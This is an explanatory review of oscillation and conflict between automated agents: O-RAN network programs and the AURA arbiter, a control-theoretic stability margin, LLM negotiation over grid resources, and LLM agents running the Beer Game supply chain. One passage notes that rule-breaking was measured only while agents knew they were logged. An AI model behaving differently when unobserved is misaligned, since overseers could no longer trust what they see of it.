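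Hashemi Natanzi and Tang present this as the first demonstration of such instability on a running 5G system, but their measurements are weaker evidence for that claim than for the arbiter.

A base station divides its radio channel into *resource blocks*, narrow bands of frequency that it assigns to phones many times a second. Operators group users with similar needs into *slices*, such as one for remote-controlled machines and one for video. Each slice has a *quota*, the most blocks its users may receive at once. In this experiment, a *cap* also limited the total for all slices.

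### Conflicts between network programs

Operators had this problem before AI agents. In 4G networks, one function balanced the load between cells while another prevented calls from dropping when a phone moved between cells. Both adjusted the offset that determines when a phone changes cells. The load balancer lowered it to move users out of a crowded cell, and the other function raised it again because phones were leaving too early. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, a survey of 106 papers, that neither function could settle. But a single vendor usually wrote both functions and could set priorities between them in advance.

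O-RAN, a set of open standards for radio networks, removes that safeguard by letting operators combine programs from many vendors. It distinguishes three types of conflict:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs set the same parameter to different values |
| Indirect | Two programs set different parameters with a known link between them |
| Implicit | One program harms a result that another manages, through a link nobody has modelled |

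How often each program acts affects the outcome of a direct conflict. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, ran an energy-saving program and a throughput program that set the same block allocation. They explain that two programs acting equally often can make the setting oscillate, while a program that acts much more often than the other prevails. To predict the outcome, they recorded each program running alone and weighted its typical settings by how often it acts. If one program acts every 2 seconds and the other every 10, the faster one gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/10), or 83%.

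The predictions were mostly close to what the team measured when both programs ran. However, they describe how often each setting occurs, not the order, so a slow drift and a rapid oscillation could look the same. The researchers also warn that the predictions may be less accurate when each program's decisions depend strongly on the other's actions, as they do in a feedback loop between agents.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, studied conflicts between two programs on a real radio link with five phones. One program set each slice's share of capacity, and the other guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one user in each of three slices. In 17 minutes their detector logged 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its slice's share, 49 in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 oscillations. The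 first two kinds were certain to occur because no slice could have more than 39% and three 40% guarantees total 120%. Only one of the programs changed the settings that oscillated, so the oscillations may just reflect that program's response to uneven traffic.

### How the latency and energy agents affect each other

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's agents changed different settings with a known link between them, which makes their conflict indirect. Both were sets of fixed rules, without machine learning or a language model, and acted every five seconds:

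| Agent | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Latency agent | Delay in the latency slice is above 18 milliseconds | Add 2 blocks to that slice's quota |
| Latency agent | The throughput slice receives under 8 megabits per second (Mbps) | Add 2 blocks to that slice's quota |
| Latency agent | Both slices meet their targets with room to spare | Move the quotas back towards their normal values |
| Energy agent | Phones use less than 72% of the cap | Cut the cap by 2 blocks |
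| Energy agent | Phones use more than 92% of the cap | Raise the cap by 2 blocks |

The researchers describe a loop that starts when delays rise. The latency agent enlarges its slice's quota to create spare capacity. The energy agent treats spare capacity as waste and cuts the cap. If the quotas now add up to more than the cap, the base station scales them all down, so delays rise and the latency agent enlarges its quota again. Neither agent has any information about the other.

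Both agents act on data up to about 7 seconds old. The interval between decisions accounts for 5 of those seconds, and collecting the data adds an estimated second. Writing a new setting into the base station takes about 0.27 seconds, the only part the researchers measured directly.

The researchers' first proposition is that overshoot from these stale data produces a limit cycle with a swing of at least

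δ · ⌈τ / T⌉

where δ is the size of a step, τ is the loop delay, T is the interval between decisions, and the brackets mean rounding up. With steps of 2 blocks, a delay of 7 seconds and an interval of 5, the minimum is 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. The proposition applies only when the gain around the loop is above 1, meaning that a small change in the quota returns as a larger one.

The published proof is a sketch with a gap. In the model, a smaller cap leads to a larger quota, and a larger quota leads to a smaller cap, so an increase in the quota leads to a further increase. This is positive feedback, as with the overvoltage relays in Spain, and by itself it drives the settings to their limits instead of making them oscillate. Delay can add oscillations, but the sketch establishes only that the settings must eventually repeat, which is also true if both stay stuck at their limits.

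### The arbiter's checks

With AURA in place, the agents can't change the network directly. Each sends a proposal that states which setting it would change and by how much, and the arbiter applies three checks:

- *Feasibility*: after the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 blocks, and the latency slice must keep a minimum quota.
- *Dwell time*: the setting must not have changed in the last 8 seconds.
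- *Deadband*: the change must be at least 1 block.

If proposals conflict, those that restore a guaranteed service level take priority, then those for throughput, then those for efficiency. When the arbiter rejects a proposal, it reports the failed check to the agent. The arbiter needs no information about how an agent makes decisions, so the same checks could apply to a language model.

The second proposition is that accepted changes eventually stop, and the final settings pass the feasibility check, if the dwell time is longer than the loop delay and the deadband is no larger than the agents' steps. The experiment's software would not start an arbitrated run if the dwell time was too short for the estimated delay.

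The dwell check covers only the setting that a proposal would change, so the arbiter can accept a larger quota one second after cutting the cap, even though the latency agent's data don't yet show the effect of the cut. A similar gap let an outdated plan go live in the Amazon outage. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of the research, found no general method for catching such outdated decisions across several control loops.

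### Four ways of running the network

The whole 5G system, including two phones and a simulated radio link, ran as software on one server. Every part used the same clock, so the researchers could measure one-way delay exactly.

The researchers first had to repair the controls. The standard version of the open-source base station acknowledged commands to change slices but did not carry them out, and it filled its status reports with random numbers. The researchers wrote their own code to enforce the commands and checked it by raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 blocks, which increased its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 Mbps.

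Each run lasted six minutes. Both phones started with 15 Mbps of traffic. The latency slice's traffic rose to 22 Mbps for 90 seconds, fell back for 60 seconds, and then repeated the cycle. The quotas started at 22 and 18 blocks, and the cap started at 48. The table gives averages over five runs in each of four regimes. The "settled" figures leave out the first 40 seconds.

| | Fixed settings, no agents | Latency agent only | Both agents | Both agents and arbiter |
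|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled swing of the cap, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing of the cap in the second load cycle | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Settled swing of the latency slice's quota | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Time the latency slice missed its target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Time the throughput slice missed its target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

With the arbiter, the cap hardly moved and the throughput slice almost always met its target. These results are clear, but it is harder to tell whether the interaction between the agents caused the original trouble.

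### How much of the trouble came from the interaction

Only the energy agent can change the cap, so the zero for the cap in the latency-only runs was certain in advance. The researchers did not run the energy agent alone, which they would also have needed to do to show that the cap moves because of the interaction.

A rough calculation suggests that the energy agent would have moved the cap a long way by itself. Each block carried 1.1 to 1.3 Mbps in the enforcement test, so 30 Mbps of traffic needs about 23 to 27 blocks, roughly half of the initial cap of 48. The energy agent would keep cutting the cap until usage reached 72%, at 30 to 36 blocks. The cap would therefore fall by 12 to 18 blocks with no other agent present. With both agents running, the average swing over the full six minutes was 18.8 blocks.

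The loop's other links are also hard to find in the data. In the latency-only runs, the latency slice's quota swung by an average of 26 blocks over the full run, but the slice missed its target about as often as with fixed settings. Delay on the simulated radio was so noisy that it usually exceeded 18 milliseconds whatever the agents did. It is also unclear why a larger quota would lead the energy agent to cut the cap, since that agent looks at the number of blocks phones use, and a larger quota doesn't reduce that number.

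The throughput slice's problems can't come only from the two agents interacting, either. The slice missed its target 55.0% of the time when the latency agent ran alone, and adding the energy agent lowered this to 40.2%.

Even the latency agent's growing quota doesn't fully explain those misses. If that quota reached 48 blocks while the throughput slice kept its 18, the base station would scale the 18 down to about 13. In an earlier test with two phones, 13 blocks carried 19.1 Mbps, more than twice the 8 Mbps target. The researchers also found that the simulator could starve one phone under heavy load or some uneven splits, for reasons unrelated to quotas. They chose lighter loads to avoid this, and processor use stayed near 10% in the agent runs, so the cause remains unclear.

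The evidence for a repeating cycle is weaker still. In the second load cycle, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the proposition's minimum of 4. A swing of 2 blocks is a single step by the energy agent. The experiment therefore did not demonstrate the predicted limit cycle. It doesn't disprove the proposition either, because nobody measured whether the loop gain was above 1.

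### Why the arbiter kept the settings still

AURA rejected 548 proposals in its five runs, and 537 of them failed the feasibility check. Another 11 failed the dwell check, and none failed the deadband check because every step was larger than the deadband. The dwell count may be too low, because the feasibility check comes first and a proposal that failed both would probably be counted only there. Still, the dwell time, which is central to the second proposition, seems to account for few of the rejections.

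The settings stayed still because the starting values led the agents into a deadlock. The quotas initially added up to 40, and the cap was 48. After about two steps by each agent, the quotas were 26 and 18, for a total of 44, and the cap was also 44. Raising either quota or lowering the cap would then have broken the feasibility rule. The latency agent could return blocks only when both slices met their targets, and the latency slice rarely did.

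Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute most of the rejections to the energy agent's attempts to cut the cap. Their counts don't separate the two agents, though, and the latency agent had a reason to request more at nearly every decision because the latency slice missed its target 93% of the time. The agents made about 720 decisions in these runs, so the arbiter blocked most of what they tried to do.

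A simple rule that the quotas must fit under the cap might have worked as well as the full arbiter. The researchers didn't test the checks separately, so their results don't show whether it would have. Fixed settings with no agents protected the throughput slice almost equally well and met the latency target more often.

The deadlock also limited energy savings. The feasibility check compares the cap with the quotas, which are upper limits, rather than with the blocks in use, so the cap stayed near 44. The energy agent would otherwise have lowered it to between 30 and 36 to match the traffic.

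Nobody has fully explained why latency was worst under the arbiter. When the researchers fixed the settings at 26, 18 and 44 and ran the network without agents, the latency slice missed its target 87.0% of the time. The settings therefore account for part of the rise from 82.8% to 92.9%. The rest may come from the agents' remaining changes, or from chance, since there were only five runs per regime. Wadud and colleagues found in their survey that research on network conflicts seldom checks whether a fix has worked. The latency figure is a good reason to check, because an operator looking only at the steady cap would have thought the network was working well.

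Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose two changes at once, such as a larger quota and a larger cap. This would break the deadlock but undo the energy agent's savings, so someone would still have to decide how much extra energy to use for a shorter delay.

AURA produced about 183 rejections every ten minutes, and the detector used by Sinha and colleagues logged about 121 conflicts over the same interval. If each one raised an alarm, either system would produce alarms at more than ten times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. A single message about the deadlock would be enough to prompt the operator to change a priority or a limit.

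Some conflicts need no response. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method that tolerates, defers or resolves each conflict, depending on how long it lasts and how confidently the method can predict the harm. In simulation, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%.

### One stability margin for all of an agent's changes

AURA's dwell time is based on delay alone. An AI agent can also learn, switch strategies or rearrange its own software, any of which can disturb a control loop. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, March 2026) gives a condition that covers all of them together.

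Their argument uses a number V that measures how far the system is from its target. With one fixed controller and no delay, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ. Each switch to another controller can multiply V by up to ν, because a state that is nearly settled for one controller may be far from settled for the next. If the agent switches once every τₐ seconds on average, then over a time t V is multiplied by at most about

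ν^(t/τₐ) · e^(−γt)

This shrinks only if ln ν / τₐ is smaller than γ, so the average time between switches, τₐ, must be longer than ln ν / γ. In the example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so the minimum average time is 1.30 seconds. Each controller is stable alone, but switching between them too often makes the system unstable. In simulation without delay, the stability boundary was close to the predicted value.

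The full condition adds the agent's other activities:

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln ν₁/τ₁ + ln ν₂/τ₂

| Term | What uses up the margin |
|---|---|
| L₁ρ | Adaptation: ρ is how fast the agent changes its controller's parameters, and L₁ is how sensitive V is to those changes |
| L₂η | Changes of goal or design, measured in the same way |
| βτ | Delay: τ is the total from sensing, reasoning and calls to other software, and β is its cost per second |
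| ln ν₁/τ₁ | Switching between controllers: ν₁ is the largest jump in V, and τ₁ is the average time between switches |
| ln ν₂/τ₂ | Reconfiguration, such as adding a planning step between the sensors and the controller, with its own jump and average interval |

Every term on the right uses part of the same decay rate, γ. If delay uses half of γ, the minimum dwell time in the example doubles to 2.6 seconds. With the paper's value of 2.5 for β, this happens at a delay of only 0.12 seconds. At 0.24 seconds, delay uses all of γ, and no dwell time can satisfy the condition.

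Eslami and Yu simulated one case that met the condition and one that did not:

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | 0.217 | −4.662 |

In the unstable case, the margin was negative from the start, before the system had visibly begun to diverge, and they conclude that the margin gives a reliable early warning. Two cases are weak evidence for that. The costs in the unstable case are almost nine times the decay rate, so that case provides little evidence about systems near the stability boundary. A positive margin is also sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a system with a negative margin may still be stable, and an alarm based on the margin could often be false.

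The same paper shows how a deadband can enforce a dwell time. Suppose an agent switches controllers when a score rises above h and switches back only when the score falls below −h. The score must change by at least 2h between switches, so if it changes by at most M per second, the switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. A designer who knows M can choose h to get the required dwell time without a separate timer.

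AURA's 8-second dwell time lets an agent see the result of the last change to a setting before changing it again, while Eslami and Yu's minimum dwell time lets the disturbance from a switch die down before the next one. A system can need both, in which case the longer one sets the limit.

The condition would be difficult to use on a real network because it requires upper limits on how fast an agent adapts and how strongly each change disturbs the system. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these limits are hard to establish when the agent is a language model. Their theory also covers only one agent, and they leave systems with several agents to future work.

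With several agents, the numbers may not all be available in one place. Suppose, in the same example, that one agent switches controllers every 4 seconds, which uses 0.197 of the 0.609 available. A second agent adjusts parameters, which uses 0.320, and a slow data link uses 0.125. Any two of these fit within the limit, but all three add up to 0.642. Each agent could verify its own share without detecting that the guarantee had lapsed. Eslami and Yu suggest either a budget that the agents share or a supervisor that regulates them all.

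An arbiter could be that supervisor for some of the terms, because it can count switches, enforce intervals and measure delay. It can't measure an agent's learning speed from the proposals alone, so the agent's supplier would have to state a limit and the operator would have to verify it.

### Negotiation between agents

An arbiter like AURA can prevent bad combinations of settings but doesn't look for good ones. Agents that negotiate might find a compromise that suits them both. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated local power grid. Two agents running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on how to use diesel generators and batteries during one hour of high electricity prices.

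The cost agent's preferred plan was to generate 0.6 MW from diesel and draw 0.3375 MW from the batteries. The resilience agent, which aimed to keep fuel and charge in reserve, would have used no diesel and charged the batteries at 0.3375 MW. Neither agent revealed its objective to the other. Both used optimization software to work out offers, and the language model set how far each offer moved.

The team compared direct negotiation, mediation by another AI agent, and a fixed procedure. The procedure averages the agents' proposals and gives more weight to an agent that has moved closer to the previous average. For example, an agent whose first proposal was 0.4 MW from that average and whose latest is 0.1 MW away gets a weight of 4. This rewards compromise without requiring anyone to know the agents' goals.

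In the trials the team describes in detail, direct negotiation reached agreement in 5 rounds and the mediator in 9. The fixed procedure reached its limit of 10 rounds without agreement. The resilience agent had reduced its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02 and would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The procedure then imposed its last weighted average.

Over 20 trials, the team scored each agent's result from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best:

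| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the midpoint because the agents traded. The cost agent gave batteries more weight than diesel, so it gave up most of the diesel in return for some battery power. AURA's agents could not trade this way because each proposal covered only one setting.

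Direct negotiation came closest to the best possible trade-offs, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues also found it the least fair, based on how evenly the agents shared the compromise in each trial. The average scores don't show this, because the gap between the two agents' averages is larger with the mediator.

Variation in outcomes matters more for an agent that runs all the time. Every trial used the same hour and conditions, so any difference between outcomes came from the language model. If the agents negotiated again every few minutes, the batteries' behavior could change even when the grid hadn't. The experiment didn't test this, since the agents settled values for one hour and never received the result.

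Negotiation also takes time. If one round took 10 seconds, five rounds would take 50 seconds, or ten decision intervals for AURA's agents. That may be acceptable for a battery schedule, but many network settings have to change faster. Researchers are nevertheless developing similar schemes for mobile networks. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), agents for two slices exchange offers over bandwidth and computing power. They use several rounds because a single offer would favour whichever agent went first.

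*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by running them at different speeds. Its arbiter calculates new network settings at every step from the agents' latest proposals, without waiting for a language model. It always keeps the settings within physical limits and the operator's rules, and relaxes performance targets in an order the operator has set. It then reports to each agent which targets it relaxed, by how much, and which limits prevented it from meeting them. The agents can use this information to revise their requests over the following steps.

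In simulation, they tested this feedback with a service-quality agent running on ChatGPT-5.6 and an energy agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. Each began with a target that the network could not meet:

| Feedback to the agent | Missed targets, service-quality agent | Missed targets, energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 24% of rounds | 29% of rounds |
| Only whether it met its target | 79% | 82% |
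| None | 99% | 96% |

The agents improved these figures by asking for less, so the table shows that they learned what was possible, not that users got better service. The energy agent at first set its new target equal to the previous round's consumption, and ordinary fluctuations pushed consumption over the target again. A small allowance, like a deadband, would have avoided this.

The hard limits held even when the researchers corrupted the proposals. In a test over a real radio link, with rule-based agents, the arbiter missed its 0.1-second deadline in 10.7% of steps and fell back on settings it had already checked. In simulations with six cells and 30 users, it finished the full calculation on time in only 71% of steps. Xia and colleagues prove that each set of settings is safe and respects the operator's priorities. They limit how far some settings can move in one step, but they don't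 prove that a long series of safe settings will stop oscillating.

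## Language models running a simulated supply chain

A long series of reasonable decisions can also oscillate when agents share no settings. Each firm in a supply chain controls only its own orders and affects the others through those orders and the shipments that follow. The *Beer Game*, a classroom exercise from MIT, reproduces this with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a row.

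Each week, every firm receives goods from its supplier, ships goods to its customer, and decides how many cases to order. In a common version of the simulation, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the shipment takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a firm still owes its customer costs a dollar. The retailer sees what the public buys, but every other firm sees only the orders from the firm it supplies.

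Customer demand changes only once in the standard game, from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week. Even so, teams of people often run into severe shortages and then pile up far more beer than they can sell.

### Ordering the same ten cases three times

Suppose a firm sells 40 cases a week and normally orders 40 to replace them. A one-off surge in sales leaves its stock 10 cases below target. New orders arrive after three weeks. Each week the firm orders 40 cases plus whatever its stock is short, and it ignores the cases already on their way:

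| Week | Stock compared with target | Order, ignoring goods in transit | Order, counting goods in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | +10 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | +20 | 20 | 40 |
| 7 | +20 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | +10 | 30 | 40 |
| 9 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | −30 | 70 | 40 |
| 11 | −40 | 80 | 40 |

The stock column shows the stock of the firm that ignores goods in transit. By week 3 it has ordered 30 extra cases to fill a gap of 10. When the extra cases arrive, it cuts its orders for too long and ends up with a bigger shortage than before. This is the same delay and overcorrection as in the two-agent arithmetic, with a gain of 1, which is above the limit of 0.62. A firm that counts the goods in transit orders the 10 cases once, and its stock returns to target in week 4.

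The firm's supplier now receives orders for 20 to 80 cases, although the firm's customers buy 40 every week. If the supplier restocks in the same way, its own orders will swing even more. This increase in swings from one firm to the next is the *bullwhip effect*. Researchers measure it with the *bullwhip ratio*, the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

John Sterman showed in a 1989 experiment that human players fail to count all the goods they have already ordered. Language models also produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further a firm is from the customer. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek or GPT models run all four firms in the chain and repeated each setup 32 times. Customer demand was random but always between 0 and 8, and the agents knew this. The variance of orders still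 rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. Models with stronger reasoning placed steadier orders overall, but the variance rose by nearly the same percentage.

Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as much steadier than people, which is mostly true of the averages. In one set of human games, the average order variance was 8,434, but the median was about 20, within the agents' range of medians (12 to 23). A few human teams lost control completely, while the typical team was about as steady as the agents.

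### Lower costs than student teams

In January 2026, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues told managers in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* that the latest models could run supply chains by themselves. They said success depended on the choice of model, the limits on the agents, the data the agents receive and the wording of their instructions. In May, the team published detailed tests of these four factors, along with much less reassuring results about reliability.

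The researchers ran each setup 30 times in a 20-week Beer Game. They compared the results with those of 11 teams of Georgia Tech students, whose costs averaged 3,207. They excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920.

A *budget limit* blocked any order that an agent could not pay for from a fixed sum. In another setup, a central program told all four agents the current customer demand. The team also reworded the agents' goal from minimising total cost to minimising a weighted average of the costs of shortages and stock. These are the average total costs:

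| Setup | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Budget limit | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
| Shared customer demand | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Reworded goal | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
| Budget limit and shared demand | – | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

The best result, 652, is 80% below the student average. Most of that reduction came from the choice of model, because Qwen2.5 was already 77% below the average with no help. The team concludes that reasoning ability matters most. This fits the large gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, but not the result for Qwen2.5, a very small model that did better than all the others.

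Comparing the agents with the student average also makes them look better than they were. The student teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735, so GPT-5 mini without help beat the average but not the median team. The best setup beat every student team. At Happily Labs (2026), a company that hosts the game online, the AI teams' largest orders climbed steeply from retailer to factory, while those of its human players stayed close to customer demand, contrary to the usual result for humans. Whether agents beat people at this game depends heavily on which people and which agents take part.

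Studies also disagree about whether sharing information helps. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing every firm's stock and backlog made orders steadier in all four of their homogeneous setups. In tests by Long's team, data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its fluctuations cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current demand alone. A firm would therefore have to test whether its agents use extra data well.

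### Different results from identical runs

GPT-5 mini's runs averaged 2,142, with a standard deviation of 906, or 42% of the average. For Llama 4 Maverick, the standard deviation was 46% of the average. Only the models' choices differed between these runs, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. GPT-4o mini varied by only 13%, but its costs were consistently high.

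The team measured the agents' consistency by comparing the orders that the same firm placed in the same week across all the runs. Perfectly consistent agents would place identical orders. The team calls it *agent bullwhip* when the variance between runs grows from one firm to the next, or from one week to the next at the same firm. In 30 runs with the small model Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's differed much more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also varied more between runs as the weeks went on.

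*Decision bullwhip* is the part of this growth that comes from the agents' inconsistent decisions rather than from changes in demand. To isolate it, the team held customer demand at four cases every week. The spread in orders still increased over time and at each stage further up the chain.

A simplified model shows how fast the spread can grow. Each firm aims to hold enough stock, on hand or on order, to cover θ weeks of forecast demand. Each week it moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order it received. On average over all frequencies, a firm then multiplies the variance it receives from the firm below by

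Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If all four agents are equally inconsistent, the factory's orders vary between runs at least 50 times as much as the retailer's. The model allows negative orders and treats the agents' errors as independent, so the compounding growth matters more than the exact figure.

The team tried to remove the inconsistency by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but large differences between runs remained. One reason is that, under the formula, halving every agent's variance also halves the factory's but leaves it 50 times the retailer's.

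The other reason is that the repeated answers share the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting goods in transit, so a vote selects the most common mistake. The firm in the worked example applies its rule the same way every time, and its orders still swing more and more. When a rule is that unstable, any small difference left after the vote will grow too.

### Budget limits and retraining

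The team then trained Qwen-3 4B with *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to good results. In each training step, the model played several games, and training made decisions more likely if they were followed by lower costs than in the other games. All four firms shared one model during training, although each agent later saw only its own firm's data.

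The team tested the trained model and a budget limit in 25-week games, again with 30 runs each:

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Trained | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40%, while the budget limit cut it by 22%. The limit reduced the relative spread as much as training did, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals, which firms don't have with GPT models. Adding the limit to the trained model improved results only slightly more.

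Training improved the ordering rule itself, while a budget limit leaves a bad rule in place and blocks its worst orders, much as a fully open valve stops a swing from growing. The team knew the total customer demand in advance and set the limit at twice that amount. A real firm would have to guess, and a limit that was too low would block orders it needed.

Training each firm's agent separately on that firm's costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training. This is a problem for real supply chains because the firms are usually separate companies with little reason to share their costs, and agents that each learn to serve their own firm can leave all the firms worse off.

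### A fire at the supplier

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested newer small models in a similar chain with stricter rules. A company could not order more than 60 units at a time or spend more cash than it had, and the software blocked and recorded every attempt to break these limits. Customers bought about 12 units per period, and any order a company couldn't fill was lost. The agents could post public messages, but the rules banned side payments and deals that would hurt customers.

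Each model played six games of 12 periods, three in normal conditions and three in which a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. Two fixed rules played the same games. One simply ordered whatever the company's customer had just ordered, and the other was a textbook rule that orders up to a target stock. The table gives the average bullwhip ratios at the two ends of the chain:

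| | Retailer, normal | Supplier, normal | Retailer, fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer's order | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Textbook stock rule | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

All three models still filled at least 94% of customers' demand in every game. Someone watching only the shop would have seen little sign of the wild swings in orders at the other end of the chain. The whole chain usually earned less than it did under either fixed rule.

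The swings came largely from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed cost per order. Their stated reasons suggest that they accounted for goods in transit. The bullwhip effect can therefore appear even without the mistake in the worked example.

The models rarely broke the rules. The software blocked 9 of their 864 decisions, nearly all of them orders the company could not afford. Amar's keyword search found no proposals for side payments, though it could have missed some that were worded differently. Violations rose slightly after the fire, but there were too few to show that the fire caused the increase. The agents were told that the software recorded violations, so the results don't show how they would behave unobserved.

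These hard limits did not prevent the bullwhip effect. A cap of 60 units is five times normal demand, and the cash limit rarely blocked anything. The budget limit in the earlier experiment helped because it was tight enough to stop the largest orders.

### Rerunning the same games

Amar also repeated the DeepSeek and Luna games with the same settings and demand. In one of Luna's fire games, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. In another, the factory's ratio rose from 6.9 to 113.4. In the second set of games, the fire seemed to multiply the factory's average ratio by about six, but in the first set it made almost no difference.

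The results still support the conclusion that both models amplified demand more than the rule of copying the customer's order did. GLM played only once, so its place in the table is less certain. Three games per condition were far too few to show how a particular model responds to a fire.

If costs vary by 42% from run to run, as they did for GPT-5 mini, the average of 30 runs is uncertain by about 15% either way, and the average of three runs by almost 50%. Even 30 runs are too few to reliably detect a disaster that happens once in a hundred runs.

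Technical failures also distorted the results by increasing the bullwhip ratio and the number of violations. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's returned no valid answer. The software treated each failure as an order for zero units and logged it as a broken rule, although the agent had not decided anything. After Amar raised the limit on answer length, DeepSeek still failed seven times because it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning.

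The same thing could happen in a live system. If the fallback is to order nothing, the next firm may read the gap in orders as a fall in demand. Copying the customer's latest order would be a better fallback for a short failure, since it passes demand on nearly unchanged.

### A typhoon warning that may be wrong

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested larger and more recent models on a problem where a language model might have an advantage over a formula because it can read a written warning. Their chain has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. The importer's goods pass through a port that may close for three days.

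On day 11 every agent learns that the port has a 50% chance of closing. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. On day 16 the port announces whether it will close, and any closure starts on day 17. Goods arrive four days after the importer orders them, so after the first warning, only orders placed on days 11 and 12 can arrive before a closure.

A three-day closure holds up about 12 units, so if the closure has a 50% chance of happening, the expected shortage is 6 units. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with formulas that add a buffer of this size, or a multiple of it, to the normal target stock. Over 1,000 simulated demand patterns, the best formula added half the expected shortage, at the importer only. It lowered the chain's cost by 6.3, or roughly 1%. A full buffer at the importer did not lower the cost, and a full buffer at all four firms raised it by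 62.8. When all four hold buffers, the wholesaler and retailer pull stock away from the importer, the only firm about to lose its supply.

The agents faced ten of the same demand patterns:

| Chain | Cost in normal weather | Extra stock ordered (1 = full buffer at the importer) | Share of goods in transit counted | Change in cost from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best formula | 593 | 0.5 | 100% | −7.8 |
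| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.89 | 69–90% | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.84 | 47–80% | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.34 | 52–84% | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.36 | 27% or less | +169.4 |

The extra stock is for cases in which the update raised the chance of closure. The warning raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand patterns. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, no model gained from the warning on average. False alarms accounted for 44% to 90% of the losses.

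Sonnet's agents lost the most and counted the smallest share of goods in transit. Sterman's human players had counted about 34%. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet ordered more when more goods were already on their way. It placed only 27% of its extra orders on the two useful days and kept ordering more during the closure. Its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, so when the update correctly pointed to a closure, the importer's backlog was three times as large as without the warning.

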